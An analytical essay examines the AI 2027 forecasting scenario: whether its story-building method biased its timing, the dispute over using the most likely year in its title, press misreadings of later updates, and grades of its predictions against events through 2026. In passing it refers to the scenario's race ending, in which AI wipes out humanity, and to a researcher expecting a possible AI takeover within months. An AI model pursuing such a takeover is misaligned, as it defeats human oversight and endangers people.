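Buehler and colleagues think that people predict by constructing a story about how they will do the task, which keeps them from using what they know about similar tasks. In a later study, students who were asked to think aloud talked mostly about their plans and little about past projects. In another, the optimistic bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the prediction.

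Max Harms applied this to AI 2027 in the MIRI review. Harms wrote that anybody who has managed a software project or built a bike shed will know that step-by-step predictions are often "wildly out of touch with reality". Wars, tariffs and new regulations happen and can cause delays, even though no particular one is likely. Harms predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight because it had left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

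The comparison with the students isn't exact, because the planning fallacy concerns people's own projects and the AI 2027 team was predicting what other people's companies would do. In the last of the 1994 studies, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish tended to guess too late. The students also wanted to finish soon, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues fear what will happen if AI companies reach their goal soon. Wishful thinking therefore doesn't explain an early date in AI 2027 well.

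The part about storytelling fits AI 2027 better. Buehler and colleagues suggest that observers predict well partly because they don't know enough about the other person's plans to imagine the work in detail, so they rely on that person's record instead. The AI 2027 team, by contrast, spent more than a year imagining the details.

Later research also gives a reason to look for delays outside the laboratory. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the date they finish it. People are worse at predicting the finishing date, because it also depends on interruptions and everything else they have to do. An AI company might be delayed by a lawsuit or a late shipment of chips, which a model of research speed could easily miss.

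### Leaving out the shocks

Lifland raised the problem of missing shocks himself on AXRP, using the example of a 3% chance each month that "some super crazy thing happens". A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave that event out, and the story will end up too normal.

AI 2027 covers 33 months between its publication and the end of 2027. If each month has a 3% chance of an upheaval, the probability of having none is 0.97 to the 33rd power, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. But a story with a single upheaval in a particular month, say June 2026, has a probability of only about 1%. The story with no upheaval is therefore far more likely than any other single story, even though it is probably wrong.

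Readers of Harms's review argued about this in the comments collected with the MIRI piece. One said that even the most likely story of a three-year plan should include at least one obstacle, because most such plans run into one. Another replied that there might be an 80% chance of some obstacle, divided among many kinds with a 10% chance each. The most likely single story would then be the one with no obstacle, at 20%. Both are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether to count obstacles together or separately, and the most likely next step depends on that choice.

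The AI 2027 team met the same problem with scientific breakthroughs and solved it differently. Each possible breakthrough is unlikely in any given month, so a story made of most likely steps would never include one. The team thought some would probably arrive before the superhuman coder, so it included a couple of the more likely ones: a way for AIs to reason without putting their thoughts into words, and a memory that many copies can share. By the same logic, it should have included a setback or two to slow OpenBrain down, but it didn't, so in this respect the story leans towards fast progress. Lifland told AXRP that "maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening".

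Adding shocks wouldn't always move the date much. Harms had expected trouble around Taiwan to slow AI down. A commenter then pointed out that AI companies were adding around 10% more computing power every month, so an interruption in supply would take many months to make much difference, and Harms agreed. In a story that reaches superintelligence by December 2027, a blockade that summer might therefore cause little delay, though one in early 2026 could cause a lot.

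Writers can also include an obstacle that never comes. Kokotajlo recalled in *forecasts vs. fiction* that in an early draft, SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, became law. The actual bill didn't, and the published story has no meaningful regulation.

### Did AI 2027 get its date this way?

This problem probably didn't directly make the 2027 date too early. The year came from Kokotajlo's overall median, not from adding up the most likely length of each stage. Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for the takeoff, or close to it. He has explained elsewhere that by "mode" he means the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive. That is the mode of the total time, which should already allow for delays.

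If he is right, the gap between 21 and 32 months in the example doesn't measure the error in AI 2027. The events within the takeoff show little sign of such a gap either, since only superintelligence comes clearly earlier than the team's median.

This doesn't completely answer Harms, because an overall estimate can have the same bias as a step-by-step one. The Waterloo students predicted a single date for the whole thesis and still finished, on average, three weeks later than they predicted. If Kokotajlo arrived at his 2024 median partly by imagining how the next few years would go, he could have left out delays before he wrote any of the story.

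Another defender of the scenario compared it to a project that someone expects to take six months. When asked to describe the project step by step, she describes four months of work. The other two months are for delays, some of which she can't identify in advance. The six-month estimate is more useful to anyone whose plans depend on the project, but a colleague who wants to improve the project may find the four-month version easier to follow and criticize.

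That is a sensible reason to write the faster story, as long as readers also get the six-month figure, but it differs from Lifland's defense. In the comparison, 2027 is the date if nothing unexpected causes a delay, while Lifland says 2027 was close to the most likely year with everything taken into account. Both can be true if most delays share a cause, as in the bottom row of the table. If the delays are mostly unrelated, a date that leaves them out should be earlier than the most likely one.

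### Surprises in the other direction

Some surprises make things happen sooner. The best evidence comes from Kokotajlo's earlier story, which he wrote in the same way. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023, and so on. (He posted a copy of *What 2026 looks like* with the subtitle "Daniel's median future", although a series of best guesses doesn't generally add up to a median.)

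In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed how his predictions had turned out. His story had America and China start fighting over chips in 2024, but the fight began in 2022. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. A system called Cicero was playing well in 2022, though only against people who didn't know it was an AI. He expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and thinks there are already billions. But he also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, and the factories were late.

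Building a story from the most likely steps doesn't always make it run too fast. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take to build. Kokotajlo thinks that is a myth, and pointed out that he had correctly predicted slow progress on self-driving cars. One story isn't enough to settle the question, particularly as his ended in 2026, before he expected AI to transform the world.

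In the five-stage example, quick stages can't make up for slow ones, because no stage can save more than its own length. But a discovery might make a whole stage unnecessary. If each of the five independent stages has a 20% chance of being unnecessary, the chance of finishing within 21 months rises from 4% to roughly 26%, about as much as perfect correlation would raise it. Someone who thinks AI research has many possible shortcuts therefore has good reason to worry less about this objection. In the three months after publishing its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, so its revisions haven't all been delays.

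### Ways to correct the pace

One remedy is to choose events at random, by listing possible upheavals, giving each a monthly probability and rolling dice to determine which ones happen. The writer could also draw the length of each stage at random, so that half of the stories would take longer than the median, as they should. The team's war games, which gave it ideas for the events of 2027, were a little like this. Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that the team had considered using a game's events as the plot but decided to write its own.

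Random events give a story a realistic number of surprises, but the particular surprises are arbitrary. If a random draw produces an earthquake in Taiwan, readers will want to know why the authors expect one, and Lifland worried that this would give critics "more ammo." A single draw may also contain no upheaval, which would happen 37% of the time in his example. The writer also has to know roughly how often upheavals occur and whether they slow AI down or speed it up, which is much of what people disagree about.

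Adding a buffer is simpler. In the example with independent stages, the writer would add 13 months to the 21-month story to reach the median. This corrects the date without making her guess what goes wrong, but it leaves more than a year in which she can't explain what anybody is doing. That is awkward in a scenario about a race, because rivals could catch up during the delay, and whether they do depends on what caused it.

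The third option is to fix the end date first and work backwards. In four experiments, Wiese and colleagues had people plan tasks such as getting ready for a dinner date. Those who planned backwards from the last step predicted later finishing times than those who planned forwards. The fourth experiment also recorded when people finished, and there the backward planners' predictions were less biased. These tasks are very different from inventing superintelligence, but the other techniques that Wiese and colleagues review aren't obviously better. Dividing a task into parts helped in some studies and not in others, and making a detailed plan sometimes increased the bias. Basing predictions on similar past projects works well for large construction projects, but it is hard to say which past projects resemble the automation of AI research.

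In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo objected to working backwards. He argued that most writers start with an ending and arrange the plot to reach it, while reality proceeds from past to future. This is a good objection to choosing the outcome in advance, but a writer can fix the date of superintelligence without deciding whether humans survive it. AI 2027 more or less did this when it set its year.

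If the writer sets a later date but just spreads the same events over more months, the company makes the same smooth progress at a slower pace, and the story doesn't explain why. She would do better to take the date from an overall forecast and then add enough setbacks and lucky breaks to account for it, choosing some at random so that she doesn't include only the ones that suit her plot.

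## The dispute over putting 2027 in the title

By the time AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and most of his coauthors had later medians. Critics say putting a year in the title gave the public a different impression.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of its two lead forecasters' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The table's figures for the most likely year come from a note on the scenario's website and from Lifland's interview with AXRP.

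| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 | – |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | – |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 | 2027 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | About 2028–2029 |
| November 2026 | The authors give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 | (same range) | – |

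Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. At the time, he was writing about AGI arriving eleven years before his own median forecast. By publication, his median had moved seven years earlier and Kokotajlo's had moved one year later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both changed their forecasts by much more than a year before. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 (reconstructed by the project from the 30% chance he gave for 2040), about 2050 in early 2020, and about 2030 that November. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Given these revisions, the difference between 2027 and 2028 is small compared with how wrong either date could be.

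The dates started moving earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown in development. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. An author at the top of the 35–65% range for AGI now has a median no later than 2027, while an author at the bottom still has a later median.

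### A curve that peaks in 2027

It isn't a contradiction to call 2027 the most likely year and 2028 the median, as a lognormal curve shows. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's median for AGI is 3.5 years away and sigma, the spread of the curve, is 0.6. Her median date is October 2028. The peak of the curve comes at

3.5 × e^(−0.36) ≈ 2.4 years

which is September 2027. In logarithms, the peak is 0.6 standard deviations below the median, and a bell curve has 27% of its area below that point. She therefore gives a 27% chance that AGI arrives before its single most likely date.

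| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 22% | 34% |
| 2028 | 20% | 55% |
| 2029 | 15% | 69% |
| 2030 | 10% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The median matches Kokotajlo's at publication, but the spread is an assumption, so the percentages aren't his.

The most likely year is an odd thing to name a project after, because it can move by a year when the forecast barely changes. In this example, 2027 is the most likely year by only two percentage points, so a small change in the forecast would make it 2028. Something similar happened to Kokotajlo's real forecast. In 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. His probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%.

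The same calculation makes a 2027 peak harder to reconcile with Lifland's forecast. If his median was the middle of 2031 and his curve was also lognormal, sigma would have to be about 0.92 for the peak to fall in December 2027. He would then have given only an 18% chance to dates before the peak. That is possible, because his published ranges were very wide. However, he said only that the team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year.

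### Why the year stayed and how the name was chosen

In February 2025, two months before publication, lead author Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027, the year in the story, to 2028. He gave several reasons, but the main one was an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing for the team's own timelines supplement.

By then the draft was nearly final, and the team didn't want to rewrite it around 2028. One of the authors later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a compromise, because giving one person the final say seemed better than "design by committee". The other authors thought 2027 was plausible enough that they were happy to help. The same author conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and the others'.

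That explains why the year appears in the story, but not why it appears in the title. The team could have kept the timeline unchanged and chosen a title without a date.

The *AI 2027* team held a survey to choose the scenario's name. Kokotajlo says he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He liked the first because it would have made the scenario an obvious sequel to *What 2026 looks like*. Before the survey, discussions with the others had convinced him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. He now thinks only his third choice would have been better than *AI 2027*, and he used that choice as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on LessWrong.

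Even the third choice had the year in its web address, which the survey listed as superintelligence2027.com. Another reader objected that the title would have described the scenario poorly anyway, because only about seven paragraphs are about what superintelligence looks like. Most of the text is about how AI gets there and when.

The author who explained the choice of year on the forum said the date's potential to spread wasn't an explicit consideration. That may well be true of the story. Preferring a short title with a number in it sounds more like a concern for attention, although wanting a short, memorable title is normal.

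### Credibility and the year 2027

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the harshest criticism of the title during an argument in which he attacked people who had once expected AGI around 2050. A commenter replied that people can be wrong in both directions, and gave AI 2027 as a prominent example of a forecast that might turn out much too early. Yudkowsky answered that he had shaken his head when he saw the title. He thought its authors were sacrificing their credibility in 2027 "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet" for short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He presumably meant that if the forecast proved much too early, the public would also stop listening to others who warn about AI and had been more careful about dates.

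His objection isn't that 2027 was too early. He has long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs", and a title with a later year would have had the same fault. (The commenter thought he had implied dates himself, with a bet about 2030 and a remark about children not living to see kindergarten.)

Yudkowsky said he hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect it to have any effect. Kokotajlo was fairly confident that it would have. He said that a complaint before launch would have strengthened his case for the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like". The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, before it had a title. Yudkowsky noted his decision not to complain as a possible error.

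Kokotajlo also told him that AI 2027 "wasn't even my top choice". This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because both of the titles he ranked highest also contained the year.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion with the philosopher Toby Ord about how to communicate uncertain timelines, objected to the choice of 2027. He knew that the medians were 2028 and 2031, and asked why the team hadn't picked 2029 or 2030. Choosing the most likely year still felt "a bit disingenuous" to him. He also expected that if 2027 passed without AGI, many people would conclude that the "tech-bro idiots" are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. He thought a later date would have kept the scenario relevant for longer, though he added that this wasn't the biggest deal.

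The forecaster behind the example curve thinks there is a 66% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, a 45% chance that 2028 will, and a 20% chance that 2030 will. If the public treats the year in a title as a deadline, she is choosing a title that she expects to look wrong when she puts 2027 in it.

Gary Marcus has attacked the presentation more generally. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that he compared the scenario with a Netflix thriller and called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". His complaint is mostly about the plot and would apply equally to a scenario called AI 2035, though a reader who agrees with him will probably see the date as part of the advertising.

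### Is it fair to use the most likely year?

The scenario's author on the forum didn't see why using the mode should feel disingenuous. It seemed fine to them as long as the date falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about the choice.

In the example, September 2027 is at the 27th percentile, so it passes the percentile test, as would any date from February 2027 to October 2031. The test rules out extreme dates but gives no reason to prefer 2027 to 2030. Whether the choice of date is justified therefore depends mostly on the other condition, that the writers are open about it.

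Another commenter gave a better reason for an early date. If you think a serious danger could arrive much sooner than people expect, it may be prudent to warn them even if you think the chance of that is below 50%. People treat most dangers this way, for example by buying fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely.

The need to prepare in time is a good reason to warn people about 2027, but it has nothing to do with whether 2027 is the most likely year. The right date for a warning depends on how bad it is to be late and how long the preparations take. On the example curve, a government that wants to be 90% sure of having its safeguards ready in time has to finish them by November 2026, ten months before the peak, while one that accepts a 50% chance of being late has until October 2028.

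A title consisting of "AI" and a year could mean either how soon a danger might begin or when the author expects something to happen. For example, *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to the latest evidence, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which is a warning of the first kind, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

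Oliver Habryka answered Yudkowsky's complaint more directly. He thinks people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly, partly to give the problem the urgency it deserves and partly so that they can stand corrected if it doesn't happen. The second reason doesn't fit this title very well. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster in the example will have seen an outcome she considered about twice as likely as not. She should move her estimates later, but she won't have been shown to be wrong. The public may think she has been, so the title exposes the authors to embarrassment that their forecast doesn't really deserve.

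Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, thought the team's dates were too aggressive but told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He doesn't expect anyone to hold it against the team if, by the end of 2027, AI has advanced so far that nobody thinks it will remain a "normal technology". If AI hasn't advanced that far, he thinks calling the scenario AI 2029 wouldn't have helped.

Barak is probably right about the two extremes. Whatever its title, a scenario that turns out to be a year early will look impressive, and one that is thirty years early will look silly. But the title could matter if AI still looks fairly ordinary in December 2027 and then takes off in 2029. In the example, there is a 35% chance that AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029. In some of those futures, a later year in the title would have spared the team two years of ridicule at the time when it would be most useful for people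 to take them seriously. The November 2026 forecasts make this case less likely than it seemed when the team chose the name.

One reader defended the title because it attracted attention. He doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much, and thought the result was still good even if AGI took longer, provided that readers properly understood the dangers and found the sequence of events believable. His claim about the alternatives can't be tested. His defense also doesn't depend on readers having understood the date, which is what the critics are complaining about.

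### What the website told readers

At launch, the foreword called the scenario "our best guess" and "one of many possible futures". A reader called Manuel posted a copy of the early text on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also has a short introduction by Kokotajlo, who wrote that the team was highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

Readers learn from all of this that the authors might be wrong, but not in which direction. The authors thought AGI was much more likely to come after 2027 than before it, but somebody who reads that a scenario is a best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, will naturally suppose that they thought the two about equally likely.

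One passage could have made this worse by describing the pace of events in 2027 as "roughly our median guess" right after a sentence beginning "Over the course of 2027". A reader could easily mistake this for a median estimate of the date.

The true medians were available elsewhere on the same day. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 and that others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or early in the 2030s, and he described their shared timeline as 3 to 5 years. The timelines supplement also gave Lifland's later date for a superhuman coder.

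On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after launch, the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the authors say they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer", and they link to their latest forecasts.

AI 2027's clarification improves on the earlier text considerably because it tells readers that the year in the title isn't the median forecast. But it uses "somewhat longer" for both Kokotajlo's median, one year after 2027, and Lifland's, four years after. It also doesn't explain to a general reader how most of the probability can fall after the most likely year. "We think AGI will probably come after 2027" would have been easier to understand.

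### The January 2026 headlines

At the end of December 2025 the project released its new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed the end of humanity. In its January post, the project complained about articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, and also mentioned the *Washington Post*. It said that some articles implied the authors had once been confident of 2027, and that most compared the year previously given as most likely with the new model's dates. It also said that most presented the model's default results as Kokotajlo's, although those results used Lifland's settings.

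The second complaint is valid for The Independent. Its article correctly describes 2027 as the "most likely year" in the original project. It then says the new model predicts that AI will code autonomously in the 2030s "rather than 2027" and gives 2034 as the "revised prediction" for superintelligence. The new dates came from running the new model with every setting at its median value, so the article compares a most likely year with a different kind of number and treats the difference as a change of mind. It also reports a delay of about three years, which doesn't match a move from 2027 to 2034.

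The article does quote Kokotajlo saying that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which a careful reader could use to correct the rest of the article.

TechCentral.ie makes the same comparison without mentioning a most likely year. It says that the authors now expect autonomous coding in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and that this pushes superintelligence to 2034. It also says that humanity dies out by the mid-2030s in one version of the scenario, but in the race ending this happens in 2030.

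The apparent delay depends on what someone compares. A median given only as a year counts as the middle of that year, following the project's convention.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as the newspapers had it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2½ years |
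| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | About 2028–2029 | 1–2 years |

The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their dates later, but wrong about how far. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has almost the same headline as the *Guardian* story, correctly says that Kokotajlo "rolled back his timeline". But Lifland's date was already 2031 when AI 2027 was published, so a reporter who took 2027 as his old date would have announced a four-year delay that same day.

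The third complaint is weaker against the *Independent*, which attributes the new dates to "the group's updated AI Futures model" rather than to Kokotajlo. But it quotes him explaining the revision, so readers might assume the dates were his. Lifland told AXRP that the website had stated, right next to the graphs, whose settings they used. The team switched the default settings to Kokotajlo's after the articles appeared.

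The project accepts some of the blame. It calls the comparison of old modes with new medians "wrong, but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The title also made it easy for journalists to make the mistake of subtracting 2027 from the dates in the 2030s on the new website.

### Disclosed, but not understood

The authors disclosed their medians on the day of publication, when Alexander's post plainly stated Kokotajlo's date and roughly where the others stood. This is good evidence that they weren't hiding what they believed, but weaker evidence that they were open enough to justify using the mode, because the website's foreword didn't include this information until November.

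The evidence that readers understood is weaker. Nobody seems to have surveyed them, but the mistakes weren't limited to journalists. One reader who was closely checking the scenario against events still confused the mode with the median, writing that its authors had repeatedly said it was faster than their mode. One of them replied that they had said it was faster than their median.

Lifland told AXRP that the title was one reason people focused on the date more than the team had expected. Some focused on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to find that it wasn't the median. He thinks the effect was good overall because many people came away believing that AGI could arrive soon, which was the team's message. He may be right, but people can learn that AGI might come soon and still misunderstand the team's forecast.

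The problem continued after the forecasts moved back towards 2027. The authors subtitled their November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "After all" suggests that they had originally expected 2027, an impression they had spent the previous year correcting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, correctly reports their 35–65% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 but then summarises it as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence, and someone who gives AGI a 35% chance thinks it probably won't arrive by then.

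This time a press error understated the change. The summary line of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, says that the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved five months earlier. Five months was actually how far AI's contribution to research speed was ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved by about a year or more.

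## What checking the scenario against events shows

The AI 2027 team treats checking its story against events as a forecasting method. The team writes a detailed path into the future, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the team estimates how fast events are moving along the path and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match.

The estimate is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. For example, in AI 2027, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six and a half months, so on this measure real progress was a little under 40% as fast as in the story.

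To stretch the calendar, you divide by the multiplier. The scenario came out in early April 2025, 1.75 years before the start of 2027. At a pace of 0.65, reality needs

1.75 / 0.65 ≈ 2.7 years

to get as far as the story does by then, which moves the start of 2027 to the end of 2027. At 0.75 it needs 2.3 years, which gives August 2027.

| Pace | Reality reaches the story's January 2027 | Reality reaches the story's December 2027 (superintelligence) |
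|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

### The team's own grades

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
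|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A typical path from the team's 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |

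The 65% depends on how the team averaged. It grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The team prefers the lower figures because it is more certain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI can do with it. That is a sensible reason, but the choice changes the dates considerably. At 58% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in January 2027 would happen in April 2028, and at 84% they would happen in May 2027.

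AI's contribution to research speed came out behind the scenario's forecast because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its old estimate for the start of the scenario.

At the 65% pace, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. After allowing for this with its newer model, it got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

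In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and got a pace of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Some of the rise probably reflects faster progress, but the team had also removed some predictions from the list: the mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the coding score, and the late-2025 computing predictions. The pace also tends to rise over time if a delay happens once and doesn't grow. The four-month delay in reaching $500 billion gives a pace of 38%, but a story that was still only four months ahead at the end of 2026 would get 84%.

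The biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which a survey showed had not moved towards the scenario's figure. One of the authors later said that perhaps they should have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't make AI advance faster or slower. This is a good argument about timelines, but dropping the measure raises the calculated pace of progress, and the argument would have been more convincing before anybody knew the result.

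The scenario's most important error about 2026 concerned China. It has the Chinese government recognize the importance of AI in the middle of that year, merge its companies' research and concentrate new chips at a single site. The team had seen no sign of this by August. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, pointed out in December that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, three of China's leading AI companies, still compete independently. The scenario was more accurate about how far China trails the United States. It has the best Chinese models about six months behind, and an index of AI capabilities put them about four months behind.

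The China error is hard to express as a pace because nobody can tell yet whether the scenario predicted centralisation too early, as it would have if centralisation comes in 2028, or was wrong that it would happen at all. If the graders leave this error out of the average, the multiplier covers only the parts of the scenario that have turned out roughly right.

### Graders outside the team

Six months after the scenario was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, so events were behind the scenario "by weeks, not months". Commenters looking at the same scores said progress was 25–46% slower than predicted.

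Both descriptions can be right, because a four-month forecast that comes true one month late has taken 25% longer than predicted. The author accepted this and stretched the calendar as the team did. If four months of the scenario take five months in reality, the strange events it places in January 2027 happen in June 2027.

The commenters also disagreed about what to count. The author credited Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, with 82% on SWE-bench Verified, three points short of the target. That score came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel and having a scoring model choose among them. One commenter doubted that it should count, and calculated that even if it did, scores had risen by 2 points a month instead of the predicted 3. The team graded itself more harshly, at 74.5%. The prediction about computer use raised a similar problem, because the makers of the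 OSWorld test had replaced it with a corrected version in the meantime.

In a more systematic attempt, somebody in Hamburg with no connection to the team turned the scenario into 53 predictions and used AI agents to gather evidence about them. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, posted in April 2026, gives this count.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
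| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) reports that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. Without the predictions rated emerging or untestable, the count is 27 of 31 (87%). It also reports that most of the predictions about AI's abilities are running late, although only four of the 53 are rated "behind". Presumably some of the late ones are among the 13 rated "emerging", which would make that category rather lenient.

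The tracker found that some dangers came earlier than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, an AI with very strong hacking abilities appears in early 2027. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, though it had not specifically trained the model to do this.

The forecasters at FutureSearch, who had been more sceptical than *AI 2027* in 2025, were struck by the same event. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of them moved their forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The forecaster admits that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate, because there is no good way to measure how many details were right or how close they came. A long story also contains hundreds of sentences that a reader can match with the news. For example, in the scenario OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees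 who sympathise with AI safety, and in February 2026 the American defense secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both, which is a fair reading. But somebody who had predicted that the government would blacklist an entire AI company, or that there would be a purge inside one, could also have claimed a hit.

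Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups of forecasters in October and found AI 2027 to be one of the most accurate forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. The comparison is useful because it shows that the usual mistake was to underestimate progress. It is less independent than it looks, though, because the overall grade Todd gives AI 2027, 70–90%, is the AI 2027 team's own.

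### The figures for the end of 2026

In February, the team said which of the scenario's figures it would track. As of December 2026, three of them have fairly good real-world counterparts.

| Measure | Scenario, end of 2026 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $81 billion at the end of October |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, on a different measure |
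| Length of coding task AI can do | About three work weeks, at 80% reliability | Up to 27 hours, at 50% reliability |

Revenue is clearly ahead of the scenario. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which is $68 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a run rate, which scales up a recent short period to a full year and is therefore higher when a company is growing. The run rate is the closer match to the scenario's annualised figure. (The $35 billion in the scenario's summary of 2026 presumably covers the whole year.) Todd put Anthropic at around $65 billion in September, when the scenario had its leading company at $38 billion. Anthropic therefore passed $55 billion at least three months earlier than the scenario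 predicted, which is at least 1.2 times the scenario's pace.

Task length looks well behind the scenario. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a task length of 27 hours at 50% reliability, doubling about every 3.6 months. The scenario uses 80% reliability, so the figure has to be converted. In early 2025 the best model managed tasks of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of four. If that ratio still holds, 27 hours becomes about 7 hours. The scenario's level for the end of 2026 is three work weeks, or 120 hours, which is a little over four doublings away. At the current rate that would take about 15 months, so AI would reach that level in early 2028, at about 0.6 times the scenario's pace.

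That calculation is rough because the ratio may have changed, METR's new tasks are harder than the old ones, and METR tested public models, whereas the story follows OpenBrain's internal models. The target is also uncertain. The three-week figure comes from the team's 2025 model, but when the team adjusted its newer model to follow the story, it got tasks that take about a year by the end of 2026. Actual progress is much further behind that target than the three-week one.

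Success on longer coding tasks may also be weak evidence of the judgment that AI research requires. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

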